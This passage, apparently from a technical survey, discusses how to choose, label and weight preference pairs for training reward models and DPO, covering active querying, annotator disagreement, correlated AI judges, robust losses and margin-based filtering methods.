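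Muldrew et al. and Oh et al. reported the most conflicting results, though they used nearly the same selection rule. Muldrew et al. trained models with fewer than one billion parameters on at most 768 labels, restarting from the original model in each round. Oh et al. trained larger models continuously on many more examples. Active selection may help mainly when labels are scarce and the model has a lot to learn, but the studies differed in too many ways to establish that.

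None of these five studies tested the smallest-margin rule on language models. Yang and colleagues recommended choosing pairs with the smallest implicit margins, while Muldrew and colleagues found that choosing those with the largest can beat choosing at random. Both could be right if pairs with middling margins are the least useful, or if each result depends on the model and judge used. A fair test would use both rules, ensemble disagreement, DeltaUCB and random choice to select pairs from the same pool of prompts and responses. People would label the selected pairs, and researchers would train both a reward model and a policy on each labelled set.

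## Getting useful answers on hard comparisons

A label helps only if the annotator can give a meaningful answer, so the best questions are ones where the annotator is sure of the answer but the model's prediction is uncertain. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner would like it to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is a bad question because the owner can't tell the two speeds apart, even though a reliable answer would rule out half the range.

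Asking about 3 and 7 metres per second splits the range at the same point, and most people could answer. Suppose the owner's reward for a speed falls by 1 for every metre per second away from their favourite, and they choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The answer to the first question then gives about 0.007 bits of information about the favourite speed, and the second gives about 0.70 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

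### Choosing questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the largest information gain, which is the BALD score applied to a person's preferences. It equals the model's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person is expected to have, so a question scores low if the person would hesitate even though they know their own preferences.

Bıyık and colleagues compared this rule with volume removal, a popular method for ruling out as many candidate preferences as possible. For two options, volume removal ranks questions by 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's average prediction, so it picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 0.5. They proved that showing a person the same option twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal. In their view, the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question often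 stopped at a different one.

Fifteen people tried both rules in two simulations (a driving task and a robot that tosses an object into baskets), and twelve tried them with a real robot. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, the information-gain questions also included fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

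The team can use the same method to decide when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty for the resources each question uses, such as the annotator's time, from the information gain and stops when even the best remaining question scores below zero.

For preference pairs, the weak point is the estimate of the person's uncertainty, which depends on a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that a larger difference in reward always makes a choice easier. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues propose a "confidence aware" response model in which people also struggle to compare items that are too different. The model places the person and the items in one space, and the person prefers nearer items. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances from the person to the two items, then

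P(A beats B) = σ( (D_B − D_A) / (s √(D_A² + D_B²)) )

where s sets the amount of noise. The denominator grows with distance, so judgments of faraway items are less precise. Suppose the person is 1 unit from the midpoint between the items, on the line that joins them, and s is 0.3. If the items are 0.2 units apart, the person picks the nearer one 71% of the time. At 2 units apart the figure is 97%, and at 20 units it is back to 71%. A rule that maximises information gain under this model therefore picks items a moderate distance apart.

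Nadagouda and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that people give unreliable answers when they compare very different items. In a test on Reddit summaries with one randomly chosen user, their method predicted preferences about as well as a search that scored every candidate pair, and it was much faster. This is evidence that the search is efficient, but it doesn't show how people answer. The assumption fits the two plans for Rome, but a correct proof and an irrelevant poem have nothing in common and are easy to choose between. A team could test the assumption by checking whether annotators disagree more often on pairs with a large embedding distance.

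### A second opinion or a new pair

If an annotator's answer is unreliable, the team can ask someone else about the same pair or spend the money on a new one. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response with probability p. A majority of 2N + 1 annotators then picks it with probability

Σ (i = 0 to N) C(2N + 1, i) · p^(2N + 1 − i) · (1 − p)^i

where i counts the wrong votes. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, use this formula to work out when repeated labels are worth buying.

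| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Extra votes help little on the most ambiguous pairs. When each annotator is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right only about 68% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 votes. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator alone. If three annotators are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the third annotator.

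Better labels don't always make a better model, because the team could have used each repeated label on a new example. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, simulated this choice on 12 datasets with annotators who were right only 55% of the time. Relabelling gave a more accurate classifier on just five of the datasets.

They found that whether to label new examples or relabel existing ones depends partly on how flexible the model is. For example, if a model can only classify people as senior citizens using a single age threshold, a few wrong labels barely move that threshold, and new examples near it help more than corrections. A model that can treat every age separately will memorise the errors, so cleaner labels help it more. In their tests on artificial data, logistic regression did best with one label per example, while decision trees benefited from repeated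 labels.

The better choice also depends on the labelling budget. When annotators were right 75% of the time, relabelling did better at first, but single labels overtook it at around 60,000 labels. When annotators were right 55% of the time, single labels overtook it at about 4,000. A large dataset contains enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

By these findings, a language model's ability to memorise wrong labels favours labelling the same pairs again, while the large size of many preference datasets favours labelling new ones. Cost also usually favours new pairs. Sheng and colleagues found that repeated labelling helps most when unlabelled examples are expensive to obtain, and a language model can generate two more responses cheaply. New pairs also cover more kinds of difference between responses. One label per pair is therefore a sensible default for training data, with repeated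 labels for the test set and for a sample that measures how often annotators disagree. In *Re-Active Learning*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) went on to develop methods for choosing between a new example and a repeat during active learning.

Both of the earlier studies assume that every example has one right answer and that annotators are as likely to mislabel one example as another. Neither assumption holds for the expense-claims pair. Collecting more votes on that pair can show how many people favour each response, but it can't make the more popular response correct.

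### Why repeated votes do not repair an AI judge's errors

The majority formula also holds only if votes are independent, and votes from AI judges are not. A single judge's verdict on a pair can vary at random from one query to the next. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) addresses this by dividing a fixed number of queries among items to keep the largest estimation error small. Repeated queries average out the random variation but leave any bias, such as a preference for long answers.

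Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

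*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem with preference pairs. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight models made the errors more varied but didn't always improve the verdict. On one dataset, a mixed panel of 11 judges was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

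Some judges are still worth adding for particular kinds of pairs. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small labelled sample to find which judges add information beyond what the panel already provides. They drop the redundant judges and call specialists only where they help. On LLMBar, which includes deliberately misleading pairs, this approach was right 73% of the time with about 3.5 judge calls per pair, against 67% for calling all seven judges. On pairs from a large public chatbot comparison, it kept only the best judge because the others added nothing.

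Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe how shared bias can mislead a quality check. For example, an annotator prefers the longer of two responses, and the AI judges asked to check that label all approve it, but they may all be reacting to the length.

Agreement among judges is much weaker evidence when they may share a bias. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and an unbiased judge approves 90% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. If the judges are independent, three approvals raise the chance to 99.5%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared preference for length makes every judge approve the label whatever its quality. Three approvals then raise the chance to only 80%. After ten approvals in a row it falls to 76%, because a run that long is more likely if the judges are biased.

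The method in *JABER* tracks both explanations and uses them to select one of five actions: accept the label, get another check, obtain a fresh label, pass the pair to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. In a fact-checking experiment it made no labelling errors, but it cost only 2.7% less than a simpler method that estimated correctness and bias separately. Most of the benefit may therefore come simply from allowing for shared bias. A team can do that cheaply by having people with the time and expertise to look past length and style check a sample of agreed labels.

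### Why people disagree

Human annotators often disagree, and carelessness usually isn't the reason. Zhang and colleagues studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators chose different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that measure, annotators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

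| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse for safety | 16% | 0% |

The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that better instructions could settle many disputes before anyone votes. Specifying how much detail the product's users want would help with the largest category. Instructions would not resolve differences in taste, and instructions on safety would replace the annotators' values with the company's.

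### Recording more than a forced choice

A forced choice hides the difference between a strong preference and a shrug. The simplest remedy is a tie button. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference that a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With δ = 1 and equal rewards, a person picks "About Equal" 46% of the time and each response 27% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 3, the person picks A 88% of the time, "About Equal" 10% and B 2%. In simulations, offering a tie option consistently reduced wrong answers. Real annotators may also choose it to save effort, which a simulation can't show.

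A tie means the annotator has judged the responses and found them about equal, while an abstention means the annotator can't judge them. Someone who doesn't program should abstain on the Python pair, because recording a tie would teach the model that the two programs are equally good.

Response time is easy to record, and a slow choice between two short answers may mean the annotator found them about equally good. But people also take longer when the texts are long or something interrupts them, so response time is a weak signal unless the team compares it with that annotator's usual time for texts of similar length.

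If several people vote, the team can keep their votes as a soft label, which is the share s who chose A. The training loss becomes

loss = −s log σ(m) − (1 − s) log(1 − σ(m))

where m is the reward of A minus the reward of B. With s = 0.6, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 60% chance, at m = 0.41. A majority label sets no such limit. Software that accepts only single labels can get the same effect from weighted copies of the pair, one for each response that received votes, as Sheng and colleagues suggest. Taking the majority also throws information away. By the Fisher information formula for noisy labels, the majority of five votes on an even pair retains about 70% of the information in the separate votes.

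A model can't learn from soft labels alone why a pair is close. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either the majority label or every individual vote. Using every vote made the predictions less extreme on clear pairs as well as disputed ones. They then tested whether a small margin could identify pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. Choosing pairs with small margins would therefore have been no better than random choice at finding these disputes.

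This is partly because one reward per response can't distinguish a tie from a split. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that gives each response a mean and a variance. It treats a reward difference below 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference, and it learns from the full distribution of votes, including ties and preference strengths. Suppose the mean difference is 0.2 in favour of A. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts 65% ties and almost no strong preferences, as for the sentences about Canberra. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 26% of people strongly preferring A and 20% strongly preferring B. This is closer to the expense-claims pair.

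This model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at finding strongly disputed pairs. It predicted individual choices as well as the ordinary model (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref, and 68.4% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2). An earlier version of the idea, which ignores ties and strengths and treats the two rewards as independent, was much less accurate, at 53% and 57%. The improvement in finding disputes is small, and the experiment didn't test whether a language model trained with these rewards gives better answers.

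### Dividing pairs between people and AI judges

Since human labels cost far more than AI labels, several methods reserve them for the pairs that AI judges are most likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by signed margin, which measures how strongly the reward model's scores agree or disagree with the AI label. It keeps the labels with the strongest agreement and reverses those with the strongest disagreement. Humans label the pairs ranked just above the reversed ones, where the AI labels are still often wrong but the margin is too small to reverse them with as much confidence. The reward model then trains on the improved labels, and the process repeats.

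On two datasets, this method was about as accurate as full human labelling while using 6–7% of the human labels. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data did better than models trained on the fully human-labelled data.

The reward model may learn the AI judge's biases. If the judge prefers long answers, the reward model will too, and it will agree confidently with the wrong labels, so those pairs never reach human reviewers. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or under 100 checks for 100,000 pairs. That is enough to reveal a judge that misunderstood the task, but a length bias that spoils 5% of the labels would produce only about five errors, which a team could easily dismiss as noise.

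A cheaper version of the same idea sends pairs from one model to another. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes using a fast reward model for most comparisons and a slower, stronger judge for the uncertain ones. This should work well for the Python pair, because a stronger judge can probably identify the better response. It suits questions of value less well, because AI judges rarely indicate when people would disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref, almost exactly the same rate as for pairs on which annotators agreed. When one response complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%, although people were divided.

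A team therefore needs some signal other than the judge's confidence to decide which pairs people should see, such as the subject of the prompt. To help AI judges label a pair, Liu and colleagues add to the labelling prompt a description of the pair, including how objective and how controversial it is, and up to eight similar pairs with verified labels. A team could use the same description to send controversial pairs to several people and objective ones to a judge that can run code or search the web.

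### Contested questions and minority views

Many pipelines drop a pair when its annotators split. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their study. Split votes are more common where people's values differ, so dropping these pairs removes contested questions from the data, along with the views of anyone outside the majority. Users will still ask the model these questions, and it will answer by extending what it learned from pairs on which everyone agreed.

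Keeping the pair with one forced label misrepresents the disagreement. Suppose annotators divide 60–40 on a whole class of questions. If one person labels each pair, 40% of the labels reflect the minority view, but each is recorded as if its answer were certain. With a majority vote of five, that share falls to 32%, and with a majority vote of eleven, to 25%. So when a question has no right answer, majority voting makes the labels less representative, through the same calculation that makes them more accurate when there is one.

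Soft labels preserve the 40% minority in the data, but the trained model doesn't preserve that share in its behaviour. A 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. At its optimum, DPO multiplies the odds of the majority's response over the minority's by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. A model that started with even odds would then give the majority's response in about 98% of the cases where it gave one of the two.

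So the objection is strongest against deleting the votes, because nobody can later recover who disagreed or why, and weaker against leaving a contested pair out of a particular training run. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such pairs, or treating them separately, so that a model doesn't learn a single viewpoint. The team then has to decide how the model should handle those questions, for example by describing both positions or asking what the user wants. It also has to have people check the result, because an AI judge may penalise the behaviour the team chose. In a small sample of unclear prompts from one benchmark, six had a response that asked the user to clarify, and the AI judge marked that response as the loser in five of the six.

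## Filtering and downweighting pairs that are already labelled

After pairs are labelled, a team can still decide how much each one counts in training. DPO treats every label as correct. A team that doubts some of its labels can change the loss for all pairs, or give particular pairs less weight or none.

### Robust losses

Robust losses assume that a fixed share e of the labels are wrong and that a mistake is equally likely on every pair. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, allows for this by training partly on the reversed label. If m is the implicit margin of the chosen response over the rejected one, then

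loss = −(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

This is the soft-label loss with the same vote share, 1 − e, for every pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that it gives a biased estimate of the loss on correct labels. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the reversed term and rescales the result:

loss = [ −(1 − e) log σ(m) + e log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random mistakes, this equals the DPO loss on correct labels.

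The slope of each loss gives the weight on the update, which is σ(−m) for DPO. In conservative DPO, the reversed label pulls the other way with weight σ(m), or 1 − σ(−m), so the total is

(1 − e)σ(−m) − e[1 − σ(−m)] = σ(−m) − e

The same steps give σ(−m) + e/(1 − 2e) for robust DPO. The table shows the weights for e = 0.1.

| Pair | Implicit margin m | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
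| Model agrees with the label | 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Even | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| Contradicted | −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 |

Both methods shift every weight by a constant, so neither treats ambiguous pairs differently from other pairs. Conservative DPO limits the harm from one bad label on a near tie. Its weight reaches zero when the model assigns the label a 90% probability, at m = 2.2, and is negative beyond that, so training doesn't keep raising the probability of one annotator's choice. But the same limit applies to pairs with an obvious winner.

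Robust DPO gives more weight to labels that could be wrong so that the correct labels together can outweigh the wrong ones. Suppose the model's margin for the correct response is 3 on each of ten similar pairs, and one of the ten labels is wrong. Robust DPO gives each correct label a weight of 0.172 and the wrong one a weight of 1.078 in the opposite direction. The total is 9 × 0.172 − 1.078 = 0.47, or 0.047 per pair, which is exactly the weight DPO would give a correct label. Under plain DPO, the wrong label would outweigh the nine correct ones and pull the margin down.

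For a near tie, this correction adds noise. At m = 0, robust DPO gives a single label 25% more weight than DPO, even if that label is nearly random. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1 and about 6 times as many at e = 0.3.

In their main experiment, they trained a small language model to complete film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs after reversing 40% of the labels at random. The average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, matching DPO trained on clean labels. But they had removed every pair whose two rewards differed by 0.1 or less, so the experiment shows only how the losses handle reversed labels on clear pairs.

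A single flip rate e also describes close pairs badly. If annotators guess when they can't see a difference, about half of the labels on those pairs are wrong. The correction term e/(1 − 2e) grows without limit as e approaches one half, because no loss can recover a preference from random labels. Setting e to the dataset average overcorrects clear pairs and undercorrects close ones.

### Reweighting individual pairs

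Some newer methods adjust the weight of each pair. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes ROPO as a method that reduces the updates from highly uncertain pairs and alternates between training and filtering. The paper's own method instead learns a function that sets each pair's weight, and adjusts the function according to a second training objective.

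Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the implicit margin to estimate whether a label is correct ("clean"), reversed ("flip") or on a pair with no clear winner ("tie"). The method first standardises the margin, using running estimates of the average and standard deviation:

z = (m − average margin) / standard deviation

It then computes a score for each possibility:

- clean: log a + z/τ
- flip: log b − z/τ
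- tie: log c − |z|/τ′

The constants a, b and c are starting weights, while τ and τ′ control how quickly the evidence changes them. A softmax turns the scores into three shares that add up to one, and the loss mixes three terms in those proportions:

q_clean · [−log σ(m)] + q_flip · [−log σ(−m)] + q_tie · log(1 + e^|m|)

The last term is smallest at m = 0, so it pulls the predicted preference towards 50/50. Training starts with plain DPO because the margins mean little at first, and the mixed loss is then introduced gradually. The mixed loss has more weight on pairs where one of the three shares dominates.

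Suppose the starting weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, τ and τ′ are both 1, and the margins have a mean and standard deviation of 1. With the correction at full strength, the method treats three pairs as follows.

| Implicit margin m | z | Clean | Flip | Tie | Weight under DPO | Weight under PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | −1 | 26% | 65% | 9% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
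| −3 | −4 | Under 1% | Over 99% | Under 1% | 0.95 | −0.04 |

The even pair keeps about a third of its weight, mostly because the method treats its label as probably reversed rather than treating the pair as a tie. This happens because the method subtracts the average margin. Once the model agrees with most labels, that average is positive, so a pair with a margin of zero falls below it. The tie score also can't build up, because its highest value, at z = 0, is just its starting value.

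On MultiPref, the average tie share rose with disagreement as expected, but only slightly, from 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous to 0.090 where they diverged and 0.100 where most of them chose a tie. Removing the tie option lowered the average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip option lowered it to 51.6%, so most of the benefit came from the treatment of contradicted pairs.

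Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method, robust DPO. PLC-DPO's lowest win rate was 41.2%. Cho and colleagues also replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with ties, meaning pairs whose responses had exactly equal scores. As the share of ties rose from zero to 30%, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. This is the best evidence that the method as a whole helps with ambiguous pairs, but it doesn't show how much the tie option contributes.

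In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compared several of these methods and their own, RW-DPO, on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They flipped some labels at random and gave robust and conservative DPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the unaltered labels.

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 30% reversed |
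|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 55.1% |

Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had reversed, so they could check whether PLC-DPO corrected those labels more than the others. The correction was spread evenly. When 30% of labels were wrong, the wrong labels received 30% of the total correction, no more than expected by chance. This conflicts with Cho and colleagues' finding that the flip share identified reversed labels with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

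If Luo and colleagues are right, PLC-DPO's success needs another explanation. General smoothing isn't enough to explain it, because at a 10% flip rate conservative DPO puts about as much weight on reversed labels as PLC-DPO does, yet had a win rate ten points lower. PLC-DPO also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. Perhaps PLC-DPO works because it shrinks the very large updates that DPO makes on contradicted pairs, whether or not their labels are wrong.

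RW-DPO treats near ties very differently. It gives each label a reliability w between 0 and 1, and models the chance of seeing that label as

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)

When a pair's weight w is 1, the model trains on it as in DPO. At w = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 the model trains on it with the label reversed. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's preference contradicts the label by more than a set amount, so ambiguous pairs keep their full weight.

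Luo and colleagues justify this with a limit on what one label can reveal. Suppose half of the labels are reversed, and the team somehow knows the true margin d of every pair. Even the best possible test for whether a given label is reversed is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a label favours the lower-reward response is 5% at a reward margin of 3 and 27% at a margin of 1, and it approaches 50% as the margin shrinks to zero. With only one label per pair, no reweighting method can identify the wrong labels on near ties, even if its reward model is very good. The team has to collect more labels to find them.

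Real margins are less informative than the ones in this calculation. In the language model experiment, RW-DPO downweighted about 30% of the reversed labels, but also 11–13% of the correct ones. At most half of the labels it downweighted had been reversed.

### Selective DPO

Filtering removes pairs completely. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on pairs that are too difficult for a given model makes it worse, even when their labels are correct. Its method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset into random halves and trains a model on each half. It does this three times, which produces six models. Each pair's difficulty is its average loss under the three models that didn't train on it. The method then drops the hardest pairs and trains on the rest, from easiest to hardest.

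Difficulty in this sense is quite stable. Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, with four models and ten training subsets for each. The models learned the pairs in a similar order every time, and the held-out loss predicted that order well (correlations of 0.92–0.93). This stability doesn't explain why a pair is difficult, because a mislabelled pair would also be hard in every run.

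On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO dropped half of the pairs. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5% with DPO to 28.9% for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The gains were smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, under a version of the benchmark that corrects for response length, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They took the DPO figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gains. But in their own runs, with learning rates tuned for ordinary DPO, the easier pairs also gave better results for four models and two datasets. Later studies, including reruns of Selective DPO, have challenged the case for filtering.

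Selective DPO ranks pairs as hardest when its scoring models prefer the rejected response, although it is often grouped with methods that remove ambiguous pairs. An implicit margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69, and any higher loss means that the model prefers the rejected response. Suppose the scoring models rank 65% of unseen pairs correctly. The other 35% have losses above 0.69, so dropping the highest-loss half of the dataset removes all of them, along with the 15% of the dataset that the models rank correctly by the smallest margins. The models prefer the rejected response in 70% of the discarded pairs, in many cases only slightly.

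Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explain the harm by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label errors aren't the main cause. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reversing every label helps only if more than half of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversal would leave 70% wrong. If the pairs were exact ties, the reversed labels would be as arbitrary as the originals. In a second test, they reversed only the labels that a reward model selected. This raised Mistral-7B's win rate by only 0.6 points, which supports their conclusion to the extent that the reward model can be trusted to identify wrong labels.

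Examples from the smaller dataset, which has about 7,000 pairs, suggest a mixture of causes. Two of the three pairs with the highest loss had wrong labels. In one of these, the prompt asked for punctuation, but the label favoured a response that added a long description of a ferry route. Pairs around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where training began to do harm, had correct labels but needed particular skills, such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. These pairs are closer to the Python pair than to a tie, because they are hard for the model only in that it hasn't learned the distinction.

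If so, a more capable model should benefit from more of the data. Gao and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the smaller dataset. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model, with the 7-billion-parameter model in between. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate from, but a threshold that suits a small model may discard pairs that a larger one could learn from. Difficulty scores also seem somewhat specific to the model, since the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with scores from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own.

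### BeeS and the case for large margins

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) propose BeeS, which keeps only the pairs with the largest margins, often a tenth of the dataset or less. Its theoretical basis is an effect they call parameter shrinkage. If an annotator's choice depends on the true difference in reward plus a random error, errors in both directions make the labels look more evenly split than the true rewards imply, so the fitted weights shrink towards zero.

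For example, suppose a clear pair has a true margin of 3, and an error adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. The better response wins 50% of the time when the error is negative and 99.8% when it is positive, or 75% overall. A model fitted to this 75% win rate gives the pair a margin of 1.1, more than a third of the true value. For a close pair with a true margin of 0.5, the same errors reduce the margin to 0.09, less than a fifth of the true value.

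Choosing pairs with large observed margins makes the fitted weights grow instead, because such pairs are less likely to have wrong labels and their errors are more likely to have exaggerated the better response's lead. Deng and colleagues argue that this growth can offset the shrinkage. Their argument establishes the direction of each effect but not its size, so the weights could end up too large. Shrinkage also matters little if the team only needs to rank pairs, because the ranking doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

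If the model can rank every selected pair correctly, it can always lower the loss by making the rewards more extreme, so Deng and colleagues recommend regularisation or stopping early. Luo and colleagues add that only pairs whose labels could plausibly have gone the other way show how large the reward differences are. A filter that removes these pairs leaves little to constrain the scale of the rewards. When Deng and colleagues trained on 6,000 large-margin pairs with β = 0.01, two models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. A lower learning rate or a single pass over the data prevented this.

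BeeS combines an external and an implicit margin because the two were almost uncorrelated in the datasets tested. The implicit margin comes from a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and here it leaves out the factor β. The method converts each margin into a rough probability that the label is correct:

p = [clip(m, L, U) − L] / (U − L)

The clip function replaces values below L with L and values above U with U. Deng and colleagues set L to −2 and U near the top of the observed margins. They then combine the two probabilities as if the margins were independent evidence:

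p = p₁p₂ / [ p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ]

Suppose U is 8 for both margins. A pair with an external margin of 6 and an implicit margin of 0 has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which combine to 0.5. A pair with both margins at 4 has two probabilities of 0.6, which combine to 0.69, so it ranks higher. If both margins are 0, the combined probability is 0.06. This low figure results from the choice of L and U, which places ambiguous pairs close to the bottom of the ranking. It isn't a realistic probability, because a near tie has about an even chance of a correct label.

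The most useful experiment for judging ambiguous pairs divides the data by margin. Deng and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs in each of several ways and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. The table gives the win rates, as judged by GPT-4. "Near zero" means a random sample of pairs with margins between −1 and 1.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
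|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| External margin, strongly positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margin, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| External margin, strongly negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin, strongly positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin, strongly negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
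| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Near-zero pairs did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, but only by 3 to 10 points. Contradicted pairs, those with strongly negative margins, did worse by 14 to 57 points. Much of the benefit of a signed-margin filter may therefore come from removing contradicted pairs, which a team could do while keeping near ties. Some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance. With 400 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate on the first two datasets is around 2 points, and Deng and colleagues didn't repeat the runs.

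The training curves support the distinction. The loss fell quickly on pairs with strongly positive margins and just as quickly on pairs with strongly negative margins, whose labels the filter would treat as wrong. On pairs with margins near zero, the loss levelled off at a higher value. Random labels would produce this result, but so could real but subtle differences between the responses.

The results also depend on how a team measures closeness, and a pair that looks useless by one measure may be good training data by another. Deng and colleagues tried a third margin, based on how much the prompt helps a model predict each response. Training on pairs with a margin near zero worked better than training on random pairs for two of the three datasets. In a later test with 8-billion-parameter models, the near-zero pairs led to higher length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores than random pairs in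 three of four settings.

### What filters remove along with the noise

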